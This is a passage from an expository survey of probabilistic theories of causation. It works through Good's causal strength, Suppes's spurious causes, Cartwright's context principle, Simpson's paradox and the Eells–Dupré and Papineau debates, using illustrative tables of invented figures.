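Resistances add along a chain, as they do for components wired in series. The quantity 1 − e^(−S) is the share of E's failures that the cause removes. The match cuts the chance of no fire from 0.8 to 0.4, so its share is one half. This share equals e^(−R), so adding resistances means multiplying shares, and a chain is therefore never stronger than its weakest link. If a burning field also halves the chance that a nearby barn survives, the chain from match to barn has a share of one quarter and a strength of log (4/3), or 0.29.

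If several independent chains join F to E, they form a net and their strengths add, like the conductances of wires in parallel. Good illustrated this with a firing squad of three crack shots, each of whom spins the cylinder of a six-shot revolver before pulling the trigger. The captain's order makes all three pull their triggers, so the links from the order to the trigger pulls have infinite strength. If each revolver holds one bullet, each marksman has a 5/6 chance of not firing a fatal shot, so his chain has a strength of log (6/5), or 0.182. The net has a strength of 0.547. The order's tendency to cause death has the same value, since the prisoner survives with probability (5/6)³.

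Adding the strengths of the chains also works for a firing squad of two whose shots are both certain to kill. Each chain has infinite strength, so the sum is infinite too. Checking whether the prisoner would have lived if one marksman had not fired gives the awkward answer that neither shot made a difference.

Salmon doubts the treatment of the revolver squad because it assigns the order less than full causal strength even when the prisoner dies. Many philosophers would say that the order caused his death because he would have lived without it, and that the odds beforehand are irrelevant. Similarly, an assassin with poor aim is fully responsible for the people he does kill.

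In 1984 Good added the example of a golfer whose tee shot hits a bird in flight. The ball drops to the ground, and a chimpanzee picks it up and leaves it on the green. According to Good, Q is appreciable but χ is negligible. Salmon guessed that Q is appreciable because the shot was so good that it would almost certainly have reached the green but for the bird, and that χ is negligible because the chain that actually took the ball there has some very weak links. But he questioned whether these events form a chain at all. Hitting the bird does not make it more likely that a chimpanzee will be nearby, so at least one link seems to have no strength. By Good's rules χ should then be zero, unless describing the events in finer detail can restore the link.

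### Salmon's two card games

Salmon's main objection is that the strengths of the links cannot determine the strength of the chain. He imagined two games in which the player rolls a four-sided die. Three times in four the player then draws from a good deck, and otherwise from a poor one. A red card wins. The games differ only in the decks:

| | Game one | Game two |
|---|---|---|
| Good deck | 12 red, 4 black | 14 red, 2 black |
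| Poor deck | 4 red, 12 black | 10 red, 6 black |
| Chance that a player wins | 10/16 | 13/16 |
| Link from rolling to the good deck | log 4 | log 4 |
| Link from the good deck to a red card | log 3 | log 3 |
| Strength of the chain | log 2 | log 2 |
| Q from rolling to a red card | log (16/6) | log (16/3) |

In both games the good deck has a third as many black cards as the poor one, so the corresponding links are equally strong and Good's rule gives the two chains equal strength. But a player who does not roll cannot win, and rolling gives a better chance of winning in game two than in game one. Salmon thought the chain in game two was obviously stronger.

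Good replied in 1980 that he could not see how the examples supported Salmon's case, "except that what is said three times sounds true". He thought Salmon had confused tendency with actual causing. The tendencies differ, as the bottom row of the table shows, but Good saw nothing wrong with equal degrees of actual causing.

Much of the conflict arises because the links are compared with different alternatives. Rolling is compared with not playing, while drawing from the good deck is compared with drawing from the poor one. The second link therefore measures only the good deck's advantage over the poor deck, even though the player could not draw from either without rolling. If people who did not roll had to draw from the poor deck, Q from rolling to a red card would be exactly log 2 in both games, and the discrepancy would vanish.

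Salmon proposed a small repair to Good's rule, conditioning each link on the state of the world at the time of the cause instead of just before it. A player who is already at one deck can't draw from the other, so the alternative to drawing from that deck becomes not drawing at all. The winning chains then have strengths of 0.83 in game one and 1.07 in game two. The repaired rule also gives a weak causal chain to players who are sent to the poor deck and still draw a red card. Good's original rule gives them none, because the poor deck lowers the chance of winning.

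The repair works less well if the effect can also happen by itself. Salmon imagined Joe and Jane, who seek psychotherapy for different sexual problems. Their chances of recovery have the same structure as the two games, with one type of therapy in place of the good deck and another in place of the poor one. But Joe's problem clears up without therapy in 1 case in 100, and Jane's in 3 cases in 4. Both have therapy and recover. Good and Salmon agreed that therapy has a much greater tendency to cure Joe's problem (Q is 0.97) than Jane's (0.29), but Good's rule again gives the two chains equal strength.

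An onlooker can see which deck a player draws from, but nobody can observe whether Jane's therapy cured her or she would have recovered anyway. Salmon thought it more likely that the therapy and spontaneous recovery both contributed. He thought such cases most need a quantitative theory. They are also the cases where it is least clear what χ is supposed to measure.

### Later measures

Later writers have mostly studied Good's first quantity, the tendency. Branden Fitelson and Christopher Hitchcock compared the leading measures in 2011, and Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, follows their list. The simplest is the difference P(E|F) − P(E|not-F), which Ellery Eells used. David Lewis's measure is the ratio of the same two probabilities. The psychologist Patricia Cheng divided the difference by P(not-E|not-F) to model how people judge what she called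 "causal power". *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) applies her measure to physical systems. Cheng's measure equals 1 − e^(−Q), the share that appears in Good's chains, so it always ranks causes in the same order as Good's.

The measures disagree about which cause is strongest. Here they are applied to the smoking figures from earlier, the match, and an alarm clock that raises the chance of waking on time from 0.70 to 0.95:

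| | Without the cause | With the cause | Difference | Ratio | Cheng | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Match and fire | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Alarm clock and waking | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.79 |

Smoking is the strongest cause by the ratio, the match by the difference, and the alarm clock by Cheng's and Good's measures.

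Sprenger (2016) argued in *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* that no single measure could meet every natural requirement. A year later he defended the difference as the only adequate measure of how much a cause changes the probability of its effect. One of his arguments concerns effects that come in several forms. Suppose extra homework raises a student's chance of passing an exam with honours from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves the chance of an ordinary pass at 0.2. Since the homework has no effect on ordinary passes, Sprenger requires that it be as strong a cause of passing, with or without honours, as it is of passing with honours. The difference meets this requirement because it is 0.4 in both cases. Good's Q does not, because it is log 2 for honours and log 3 for passing.

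Good's result is acceptable if the aim is to measure how close a cause comes to being sufficient, because the homework comes closer to guaranteeing a pass than to guaranteeing honours. The difference in probabilities gives sufficient causes no special status. A sufficient cause that raises a probability from 0.9 to 1 scores only 0.1, well below the match, whereas Good's measure gives every such cause the highest possible score.

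Sprenger also favours the difference because it multiplies along a chain. Multiplication fails in cases like Salmon's games, where the middle stage has a third alternative, not drawing at all, and Salmon's claim that differences are no better than Q in this respect holds only for such cases. If non-players drew from the poor deck, the differences for the two links in game one would be 0.75 and 0.5, and their product, 0.375, would equal the difference that rolling makes to winning.

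Good excluded non-causes such as barometers by conditioning on the whole state of the world. Sprenger instead compares what happens when someone sets the cause from outside, as researchers do in a medical trial when they assign patients to a drug at random. He measures strength relative to a chosen set of variables and a chosen population. This makes strength possible to estimate, but it also means that a cause can have different strengths in different populations.

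*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) proposes a measure for quantities that take many values, where comparing averages can miss an effect. For example, a drug might leave patients' average blood pressure unchanged but make individual readings far more erratic. The measure is the relative entropy between the original probabilities and those that result from mathematically cutting the causal link. Relative entropy is an average weight of evidence, the same quantity Good used for his measure.

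Sprenger explicitly leaves aside degrees of actual causation, the subject of Good's χ. Sprenger's figures measure how much difference a cause can be expected to make, not how far it was responsible for an event that has already happened.

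## How did Suppes tell genuine causes from spurious ones?

Good kept barometers from counting as causes of storms by conditioning on the complete state of the world, which nobody knows. Suppes wanted a test that scientists could apply to the events their own theories and experiments describe. In *A Probabilistic Theory of Causality* he started with all the events that look like causes, then gave rules for discarding some of them.

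### Prima facie causes

An event C is a prima facie ("at first sight") cause of an event E if C occurs earlier than E, P(C) > 0, and P(E|C) > P(E).

Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, illustrates the definition with data on 818 people exposed to cholera. Of these, 749 escaped the disease, a rate of 0.916. Among the 279 who had been inoculated, 276 escaped, a rate of 0.989. Inoculation is therefore a prima facie cause of escaping cholera. It is also a negative cause of catching it, meaning that it lowers the probability, here from 0.084 to 0.011.

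Suppes called C a sufficient cause of E if P(E|C) equals 1. Sufficient causes are thus prima facie causes that give their effects the highest possible probability, and the definition does not imply that other prima facie causes are incomplete.

The evidence for a prima facie cause can be weak. In a Norwegian study that Suppes cites, 2,642 of 8,278 men had a low intake of vitamin A. By March 1973, 19 of the 8,278 had developed the types of lung cancer studied, and 14 of those 19 had a low intake. The rate was 0.0053 among men with a low intake and 0.0023 overall, so low intake is a prima facie cause of lung cancer. Suppes thought the result was worth investigating but too fragile to justify telling smokers to eat carrots.

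### The barometer

Suppose that atmospheric pressure is low on 200 days in 1,000. The barometer falls on 95 per cent of those days and on 5 per cent of the others. A storm follows 70 per cent of low-pressure days and 5 per cent of the others, whatever the barometer does. These invented figures give the following table.

| | Storm | No storm | Total | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
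| Low pressure, barometer falls | 133 | 57 | 190 | 0.70 |
| Low pressure, barometer steady | 7 | 3 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Normal pressure, barometer falls | 2 | 38 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Normal pressure, barometer steady | 38 | 722 | 760 | 0.05 |
| All days | 180 | 820 | 1,000 | 0.18 |

The barometer falls on 230 days, and storms follow on 135 of them. Its fall raises the probability of a storm from 0.18 to about 0.59, so it is a prima facie cause. But on low-pressure days the probability is 0.70 whether or not the barometer falls, and on other days it is 0.05 either way.

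Suppes gave two definitions of a spurious cause, and the barometer meets both. The single-event definition, which he called spurious "in sense one", requires an event F, earlier than C, such that

P(C and F) > 0

P(E|C and F) = P(E|F)

P(E|C and F) ≥ P(E|C)

Low pressure is such an event. The equation holds because both sides are 0.70, and 0.70 is greater than 0.59.

The final inequality prevents some absurd results. Without it, a dropped match would be a spurious cause of a field fire merely because heavy rain might have soaked the field that morning, and a soaked field would not have burned with or without the match. Reiss (2016), in *Suppes' Probabilistic Theory of Causality and Causal Inference in Economics*, states the inequality but seems to misapply it. In his example, noticing a homeless person makes most people feel empathy but makes no difference to extreme psychopaths. He takes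 the inequality to hold and concludes that, by the single-event definition, noticing is a spurious cause of empathy. But the inequality fails, because psychopaths who notice are less likely to feel empathy than people who notice in general.

The partition definition, "sense two", uses a partition, a set of events of which exactly one must occur, such as low pressure and normal pressure. C is a spurious cause of E if there is a partition earlier than C in which every member F can occur together with C and P(E|C and F) = P(E|F). Any cause that is spurious by this definition is also spurious by the other one, because P(E|C) is an average of the probabilities P(E|C and F). For at least one F, P(E|C and F) must therefore be at least as high as P(E|C), as the inequality in the other definition requires.

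Suppes defined a genuine cause as a prima facie cause that is not spurious. He had two definitions of "spurious", and so two of "genuine", and in 1970 he did not choose between them.

### How the theory differs from Reichenbach's

Suppes assumed that causes precede their effects, so he did not need forks to determine the direction of time, and he did not define them. His definitions still overlap with Reichenbach's. As Salmon points out, if the event that screens off the other two from each other in a conjunctive fork comes first, it and its absence form a partition of the kind Suppes requires. The earlier of the other two events is then a spurious cause of the later one.

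On Suppes's account, the event that screens off a spurious cause need not itself be a cause. In Crasnow's example, Brown takes an early bus whenever his secretary has arranged an appointment. The bus ride screens off the secretary's coffee from the visitor's arrival, so Suppes could conclude that the coffee does not cause the arrival without concluding that the bus ride does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Reichenbach's and Suppes's definitions of a cause as equivalent, which is roughly true of the single-event definition. But Suppes had a different reason for his, as Hitchcock (2010) shows in *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* with an example that has no common cause. In a game version of the example, a player tosses a coin and then opens a box. After heads, the player opens box 1 or box 2 with probability 0.5 each. After tails, the player opens box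 1 or box 2 with probability 0.25 each, and box 3 with probability 0.5. Boxes 1 and 2 each contain a prize half the time, and box 3 never does.

Opening box 1 raises the probability of winning from 0.375 to 0.5. After heads, however, the only alternative is box 2, which also gives a probability of 0.5. Suppes denied that opening box 1 causes the win, because the coin had already fixed the probability at 0.5.

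That seems right after heads but wrong after tails, when the probability of winning is 0.25 until the player opens box 1 and 0.5 afterwards. Box 1 is a spurious cause on every play under the single-event definition and a genuine cause on every play under the partition definition. Wolfgang Spohn (1983), in *Probabilistic causality*, blamed the single-event definition for allowing F to be an event that never happened. If an arsonist had hidden a device in the field that was certain to set it alight by evening, the match would have made no difference to the probability of a fire. The definition therefore makes the match a spurious cause of the fire even if there was no arsonist. Spohn required F to have occurred, which makes opening box 1 a spurious cause after heads but not after tails.

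### Direct and indirect causes

An indirect cause acts through something in between. In Spohn's example, a central bank raises interest rates, then the amount of money in circulation shrinks and inflation falls. The rate rise makes lower inflation more likely, but it may make no further difference once the amount of money has shrunk. Suppes defined C as an indirect cause of E if C is a prima facie cause of E and a partition of events occurring between them screens C off from E. This differs from the partition definition of a spurious cause only in when the partition occurs. A direct cause is a prima facie cause that is not indirect.

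Suppes's definition of a direct cause has an odd consequence because it applies to all prima facie causes, including spurious ones. If a theory describes only pressure, barometers and storms, nothing comes between the barometer's fall and the storm, so the fall is both a spurious and a direct cause of the storm.

### Otte's criticism

In *A critique of Suppes' theory of probabilistic causality*, Otte (1981) argued that Suppes' definitions fail to separate genuine causes from spurious ones, or direct causes from indirect ones. He also argued that modified versions of the definitions still face counterexamples. According to *The Unanimity Theory and Probabilistic Sufficiency*, some of his cases involve one property that is probabilistically sufficient for another. He also discussed interactive forks, such as Salmon's example of two pool balls.

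Two sequences of events show why sufficiency causes trouble. In one, somebody strikes a match, the match lights a fuse, and the fuse sets off a firework. In the other, the pressure drops, a barometer falls, and a storm breaks. If, in each sequence, either all three events happen or none does on every occasion, the two sequences have the same pattern of probabilities and the same time order. Yet the burning fuse causes the explosion, while the falling barometer does not cause the storm.

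Suppes's definitions cannot distinguish them. Under the single-event definition both are spurious, because once the match is struck the probability is already 1 and the fuse adds nothing to it. Under the partition definition both are genuine. Every member of the partition must be able to occur together with the burning fuse, and "no match" cannot, because the fuse never burns unless somebody strikes the match.

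No partition can make a sufficient cause spurious. If P(E|C) equals 1, then P(E|C and F) equals 1 for every F in the partition. The equation in the definition then requires P(E|F) to be 1 for every F, which would make E certain. C could not then raise E's probability, so it would not be a prima facie cause. A barometer that was never wrong would therefore count as a genuine cause of storms under this definition.

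The same difficulty affects Suppes's distinction between direct and indirect causes. The match sets off the firework through the fuse, but it counts as a direct cause of the explosion because "the fuse does not burn" never occurs together with a struck match.

One reply is that real sequences have exceptions. If somebody occasionally knocks the barometer, it will fall without a storm, and if a stray spark occasionally lights the fuse, the firework will go off without a match. The partition definition then gives the right answer in both cases. But the correct verdict about the fuse then depends on whether stray sparks ever occur, and they have nothing to do with how a burning fuse sets off a firework. The theory also goes wrong for sufficient causes, which Suppes intended it to cover as a special case.

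### Particular cases

Suppes deliberately left open whether his definitions concern kinds of event or particular events. Germund Hesslow objected that if general causal relations are only statistical, nothing follows from them about a particular case, so people must either draw invalid conclusions or stop talking about particular causes.

In 1984 Suppes agreed that no such inference is logically valid, but denied that it has to be. Someone who sees heavy clouds and a drop in pressure concludes that rain is likely this afternoon, although neither guarantees it. Likewise, the average life expectancy of 45-year-old American men gives an estimate for one of them, which should change with information about his health, ancestry and job. Suppes was close to the Bayesian view that probabilities are degrees of belief, so he could assign a probability directly to a single event.

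This answers the objection for prediction. It helps less in finding the cause of an event that has already happened, such as a particular smoker's lung cancer.

Hesslow also argued that medical reasoning presupposes determinism. If Jones has a disease that always kills, takes a new drug and recovers, doctors credit the drug because they have ruled out every other cause. Suppes replied that hardly any disease kills everyone who has it, so doctors usually have to compare recovery rates with and without the drug. He added that doctors could reach the same conclusion if they believed that most cases, rather than all, have an identifiable cause.

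Suppes was more willing to concede points about causes that seem to lower the probability of their effects. Deborah Rosen had defended him on two such cases, a golf ball that bounces off a branch into the hole and Hesslow's example of a contraceptive pill that can cause thrombosis. Suppes admitted that his 1970 treatment of the golf ball had not taken enough account of the physics.

### Causes relative to a framework

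In the same article Suppes described a problem for his own definitions. If the probabilities are neither 0 nor 1, anyone who has seen the data can invent an earlier event that makes a prima facie cause spurious. In the cholera data, for example, one could list the names of the 749 people who escaped. They had those names before the inoculations, so having a listed name counts as an earlier event. Whether or not they were inoculated, everyone on the list escaped and everyone off it caught cholera. Having a listed name therefore screens off inoculation, so inoculation counts as a spurious cause under both definitions.

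The list matters because something like it would exist if determinism were true. Suppose the state of the world before the inoculations fixed who would catch cholera. The possible earlier states would then divide into those that lead to a given person's illness and those that do not. This partition would make inoculation spurious, along with every other prima facie cause that is not sufficient for its effect. With no limit on what counts as an event, an insufficient cause could be genuine only if determinism were false.

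Suppes therefore proposed to define a genuine cause relative to a set of concepts, which determines which events count. Reiss reports that Suppes had always held that causal relations are relative to a conceptual framework, such as a scientific theory or a series of experiments. The framework also supplies the probabilities, because Suppes treated them as features of a theory's model. The list of names does not belong to any medical theory, so it cannot make inoculation a spurious cause.

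A cause can be genuine in one framework and spurious in another. In a framework that contains barometers and storms but not pressure, a falling barometer is a genuine cause of storms. Suppes (1982), in *Problems of Causal Analysis in the Social Sciences*, gives an example from his work on learning. Two people respond on a series of trials, and after each response they each receive a reinforcement, such as a signal showing which response was correct. In the model, a reinforcement moves the probability of a response a fixed fraction of the way towards a new value. One person's response is a prima facie cause of the other's later responses, but Suppes classifies it as spurious because only the earlier reinforcements are genuine causes in the model.

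That classification is doubtful by his own definitions. The reinforcement one person receives may depend on what the other has just done. If so, the reinforcement comes between the other person's response and the effect, which should make the response an indirect cause.

Relativity to a framework need not make causation a matter of opinion. People choose which events to include, but not how those events are related. Anyone who adds air pressure to the barometer framework will find that the barometer reading makes no further difference to the probability of a storm. A sailor who had never heard of air pressure still could not prevent a storm by holding up the mercury. Calling the reading a genuine cause in the sailor's framework therefore means only that nothing the sailor has considered so far explains away its correlation with storms, not that it causes them. Suppes's definition works better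 as an account of what the evidence supports than as an account of what causation is.

Suppes's verdicts are relative to a framework of events, and Spohn pointed out that they can change in either direction as relevant events are added. Suppose that psychoanalysis prolongs a neurosis in rich patients and shortens it in poor ones, so that on average treated and untreated patients recover at the same rate. Psychoanalysis is then not even a prima facie cause of recovery, and Suppes's rules can only discard prima facie causes, not add them. Yet dividing the patients by income shows that it affects both groups. A further event might make the effect disappear again, and another might restore it. To end this process, Spohn conditioned on everything that actually happened before the effect, apart from the cause itself.

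Suppes doubted that the process has an end. He compared it to an insurer's choice of which facts about a customer to use in setting a premium, where the insurer has to stop somewhere but nothing dictates where. According to Reiss, he was also reluctant to say that any set of variables includes all the common causes, unless a specific theory determines what they are. About thirty years after the book, in *Some Remarks on Probabilistic Causes*, he wrote that the book's framework had never been ideal for physics, and he recommended studying the different causal models that different sciences use.

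## Which other factors have to be held fixed?

Suppes's rules can only discard prima facie causes, so they miss any genuine cause that lowers the overall probability of its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms with pointing out, at about the same time, that such causes can exist.

### A cause that looks like a preventer

Suppose that half of 1,000 people live in the country, where 80 per cent smoke, and half in a polluted city, where 20 per cent smoke. These invented figures give their rates of lung cancer:

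| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Total | Probability of lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country smokers | 40 | 360 | 400 | 0.10 |
| Country non-smokers | 5 | 95 | 100 | 0.05 |
| City smokers | 30 | 70 | 100 | 0.30 |
| City non-smokers | 100 | 300 | 400 | 0.25 |
| All smokers | 70 | 430 | 500 | 0.14 |
| All non-smokers | 105 | 395 | 500 | 0.21 |

Smoking adds 5 percentage points to the risk of cancer in both the country and the city, yet smokers as a whole get less cancer than non-smokers because most of them live in the country. Living in the city adds 20 points to the risk, and only 20 per cent of smokers live there, compared with 80 per cent of non-smokers. Relative to non-smokers, smokers' risk is therefore 12 points lower (0.6 × 20) because of where they live and 5 points higher because they smoke, which makes it 7 points lower overall.

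Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after E. H. Simpson, who discussed it in 1951, though G. Udny Yule had covered it in a much earlier statistics textbook. Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) illustrates it with smoking and heart disease. If smokers exercise much more than other people, and exercise prevents heart disease more effectively than smoking causes it, smokers may have less heart disease on average.

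In the lung cancer table, smoking is neither causally relevant to the disease by Reichenbach's definition nor a prima facie cause by Suppes's.

### Comparing like with like

Cartwright's repair was to compare people only with others who are alike in every other factor that matters. A full specification of those factors, each of them present or absent, is a background context. On her principle, C causes E if and only if, for every background context K,

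P(E|C and K) > P(E|not-C and K)

In the table the contexts are country and city, and smoking satisfies the principle in both. The principle also rules out the barometer's fall as a cause of the storm, because the fall makes no difference to the chance of a storm once air pressure is held fixed. Cartwright thought that in every known case where a cause fails to raise the probability of its effect, the reason is the same as in the smoking example, that the cause is correlated with some more powerful factor.

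Skyrms proposed a weaker condition, that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in at least one context and lower it in none. The two conditions differ when the cause makes no difference in some contexts. A dropped match does not raise the probability of a field fire if an arsonist's device is certain to start one anyway, or if the grass is so wet from rain that nothing could start a fire. Cartwright amended her principle to exempt contexts in which the effect is certain, but the amendment does not cover the wet field. She also admitted that she had no natural way to treat an effect whose probability can rise only to a certain ceiling. Skyrms's condition allows all these cases.

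### What belongs in a context

A context for testing whether smoking causes lung cancer has to include every other factor that causes or prevents lung cancer, but it must leave out anything that smoking itself causes. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, tar screens off smoking from cancer, as flu screened off the ill housemate from the fever. Anyone who held tar fixed would wrongly conclude that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer.

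Ellery Eells developed Cartwright's theory most fully, in a 1991 book. Hitchcock's *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* (1993) explains that Eells also chose not to hold fixed the effects of the effect, such as weight loss from cancer, or by-products of the steps between smoking and cancer, such as a stain that tar leaves on the lung. Eells did hold fixed factors that alter how much difference smoking makes, even if they neither cause nor prevent cancer by themselves.

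Cartwright admitted that her rule against holding fixed the effects of the cause excludes too much. When tar in someone's lungs comes from coal fires, it is a separate cause of cancer and ought to be held fixed, but the rule omits tar for everyone because smoking can cause it. She could not see how to correct this without referring to what caused the tar in each person.

Causally irrelevant factors must not be held fixed. Cartwright discusses the graduate school at Berkeley, which was accused of discriminating against women because it rejected a higher proportion of them than of men. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. William O'Connell examined the 85 departments separately and found that most admitted women at about the same rate as men or a higher rate. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most of their applicants. But suppose the difference had disappeared only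 when applicants were sorted by how well they could roller-skate. That would not be a defence, because skating ability, unlike applying to a crowded department, does not cause rejection.

One might object that a correlation between skating and admission would be an accident of limited data, absent from the true probabilities. Cartwright replied that such correlations can pass any statistical test and persist across time and random samples, so the objector needs an account of "true" probability that excludes them. Anyone who accepts Reichenbach's common cause principle can also reply that a correlation this stable must have a causal explanation, but that explanation might show that the skating figures were relevant after all.

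Holding every other relevant factor fixed still doesn't settle what to compare the cause with. Hitchcock uses an example from Paul Humphreys, in which patients recover with probability 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose of a drug and 0.9 on a strong dose. If equal numbers receive the placebo and the strong dose, patients not on the moderate dose recover with probability 0.55. The moderate dose therefore counts as preventing recovery, although patients who take it are twice as likely to recover as those on the placebo. This verdict depends on what share of the other patients take the strong dose, which has nothing to do with how the moderate dose acts on the body.

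### The circularity objection

The rule for contexts uses the word "cause". To find out whether smoking causes cancer, one must already know what else causes cancer and what smoking causes. The principle therefore cannot define causation in terms of probability, and Cartwright did not claim that it did.

The figures to compare in the table depend on whether smoking affects where people live. If people live in the country because they smoke, perhaps because city landlords refuse smokers, then where they live is an effect of smoking and does not belong in the context. The figures to compare are then 0.14 and 0.21, and smoking prevents lung cancer by getting people out of the polluted air, even though every number in the table is the same as before. Cartwright accepted that two worlds could have all the same statistical laws but different causal laws.

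The principle still rules out some combinations of causal claims and probabilities. Hitchcock also reduces what it has to assume to a single undefined notion, causal relevance. Given that notion, probabilities can determine whether a relevant factor promotes or inhibits its effect. Twardy and Korb, in *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation*, go further and call it a misconception that the theory was ever supposed to reduce causal claims to probabilistic ones.

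Cartwright thought that her principle could at least tell causes from effects without mentioning time, because the contexts for testing whether smoking causes cancer differ from those for testing whether cancer causes smoking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wayne Davis and Eells showed that the principle sometimes counts effects as causes of their own causes. This happens in the original version of the example if where people live is the only thing that influences whether they smoke. In the country 80 per cent of people smoke, but 40 of the 45 people with cancer do (89 per cent). In the city 20 per cent of people smoke, but 30 of the 130 with cancer do (23 per cent). Cancer raises the probability of smoking in both contexts, so by Cartwright's principle it causes smoking. Eells avoided this result by requiring causes to come before their effects.

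### Effective strategies

Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that science can do without causes and needs only laws of association, which state how often things occur together. Cartwright agreed that causal laws do not reduce to laws of association but thought science needs them too. She began her argument with a letter from TIAA, a company that insures college teachers. TIAA told her that its policyholders live longer on average than people insured elsewhere, but that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. Giving up smoking, by contrast, is an effective way to live longer. Cartwright took this difference in effectiveness to be objective, meaning that it does not depend on what anyone believes or wants.

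The probability of a long life given a policy does not capture the difference, since it is higher for policyholders. Cartwright instead averaged over background contexts, weighting each by its probability. Suppose that someone who must decide whether to smoke is equally likely to end up in the country or the city. The risk of lung cancer is then

with smoking: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20

without smoking: 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.15

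Not smoking is therefore an effective way to avoid cancer, although cancer is more common among the non-smokers in the table. The result depends on dividing people by where they live, and dividing them by some other factor could reverse it. Cartwright concluded that only causal laws determine the right division, so if there is an objective fact about which strategies work, causal laws must be objective too.

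This shows that the probabilities of a few chosen factors do not determine which strategies work. A defender of reduction needs the probabilities of all factors together to determine which ones work, and that could still be true.

### Can probabilities supply the missing causes?

David Papineau once defended reduction but now rejects it. Papineau (1985), in *Probabilities and Causes*, pointed out that a researcher need not hold every other cause fixed, only those correlated with the candidate cause. If asbestos exposure is equally common among smokers and non-smokers within both the city and the country, it cannot distort the comparison between them. This explains how people can discover causes without a complete list of them. The circularity remains, however, because one still has to know which correlated factors are causes.

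In the same year he proposed, in "Causal Asymmetry", that the pattern of probabilities could itself fix the direction of causation. Papineau (1988), in *Response to Ehring's 'Papineau on Causal Asymmetry'*, restated the idea without presupposing any causal knowledge. He starts with a map in which plain lines join connected factors, and looks for a way to turn the lines into arrows. Each factor at the tail of an arrow produces the one at its head only in combination with background conditions. On Papineau's account, the arrows point from causes to effects if those background conditions are all independent of one another.

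A later version, which Papineau, in *Metaphysics over Methodology*, adapted from Daniel Hausman, is simpler. A causes B if and only if

- A and B are correlated,
- everything correlated with A is correlated with B, and
- something correlated with B is not correlated with A.

Suppose that asbestos exposure is correlated with lung cancer but not with smoking. Then cancer cannot cause smoking, because if it did, people exposed to asbestos would smoke more. Cheap tobacco, by contrast, is correlated with both smoking and cancer, as we would expect if smoking causes cancer. None of the three conditions is stated in terms of causes. Once we have used them to determine which factors cause which, we can work out the contexts and make Cartwright's comparisons.

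Critics object that researchers never draw causal conclusions from statistics without making some causal assumptions. Papineau replied that this is a limitation of people who study a few variables at a time. Reducing causation to probabilities requires only that the correlations among all the factors in the world determine the causes, whether or not anyone could survey all those factors.

A modified version of the smoking example defeats this reply. If 62.5 per cent of country people and 37.5 per cent of city people smoked, with the same cancer rates as before, smokers and non-smokers would both have an overall cancer rate of 17.5 per cent. Smoking and cancer would then be uncorrelated, so by the three conditions smoking would not cause cancer. We would expect the same correlations among the three factors if smoking and cancer were unconnected and each influenced where people live.

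Such an exact balance would be a fluke, and a researcher can reasonably ignore the possibility. It is still a problem for a theory that identifies causation with the pattern of correlations, because here smoking raises the risk of cancer in both places without producing the pattern. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives this kind of case as a main reason for abandoning his earlier view. He thinks that the threat of circularity "can be finessed", by taking the causal pattern that survives however many further factors one adds, but that "probabilistic theories of causation are no good" even so. He now identifies causation with a structure of deterministic laws underlying the correlations.

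### Dupré's rare gene

Cartwright's principle requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every context. Eells called such a factor a positive cause. A negative cause lowers the probability in every context, a neutral factor leaves it unchanged in every context, and a mixed cause's influence on it varies between contexts. Eells defined all four relative to a population. In the table, smoking is a positive cause of lung cancer.

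John Dupré objected in 1984 that the requirement is too strict. Suppose one person in 1,000 carries a gene that makes smoking lower their risk of lung cancer by 10 percentage points. Smoking is then a mixed cause in the population as a whole, so on Cartwright's principle the claim that smoking causes lung cancer is false. Since nobody can rule out such a gene, nobody would have good reason to believe the claim. Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality: A Rejoinder to Ellery Eells*, says that philosophy would then have vindicated the tobacco industry's apologists.

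Dupré proposed that C causes E if it raises the probability of E in a fair sample, one that represents the whole population. This weights each context by its share of the population, as Cartwright did for strategies. By this criterion, smoking causes lung cancer in the original example, because the average risk is 20 per cent with smoking and 15 per cent without. The gene would reduce the difference from 5 points to 4.985. Dupré's criterion is close to what a randomised trial measures.

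Eells (1987), in *Probabilistic Causality: Reply to John Dupré*, defended the stricter requirement. He could say that smoking is a positive cause among people without the gene and a negative cause among carriers, which is more informative than an average. Cartwright treated combinations of factors similarly. Acid and alkali poisons each kill, but someone who swallows both may survive, so she concluded that acid without alkali causes death. On the same approach, smoking without the gene would be a cause of cancer.

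Eells also argued that averaging makes causation depend on irrelevant facts about a population. Suppose smoking lowers the risk of a heart attack by 4 points in people who exercise and raises it by 6 in people who don't. By Dupré's criterion, smoking causes heart attacks if half the population exercises and prevents them if 70 per cent does. Dupré accepted this. He argued that smoking would also have had different effects if human biochemistry had been different, and he saw no reason why habits should matter less than biochemistry.

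Eells called average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". Papineau answered that it is exactly the concept people need when they have to act without knowing which context they are in. That defends its usefulness well, but it does not show that the average is more than a summary of what happens in the separate contexts.

### A dispute about causes or about a word?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Eells and Dupré disagree only about how to use the word "cause". This seems right for the rare gene. Both accept that smoking raises the risk for most people, lowers it for carriers and raises it on average, so they have no remaining disagreement about the gene or the disease. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts more generally that philosophers should look for a single causal relation, since events can be connected in many ways.

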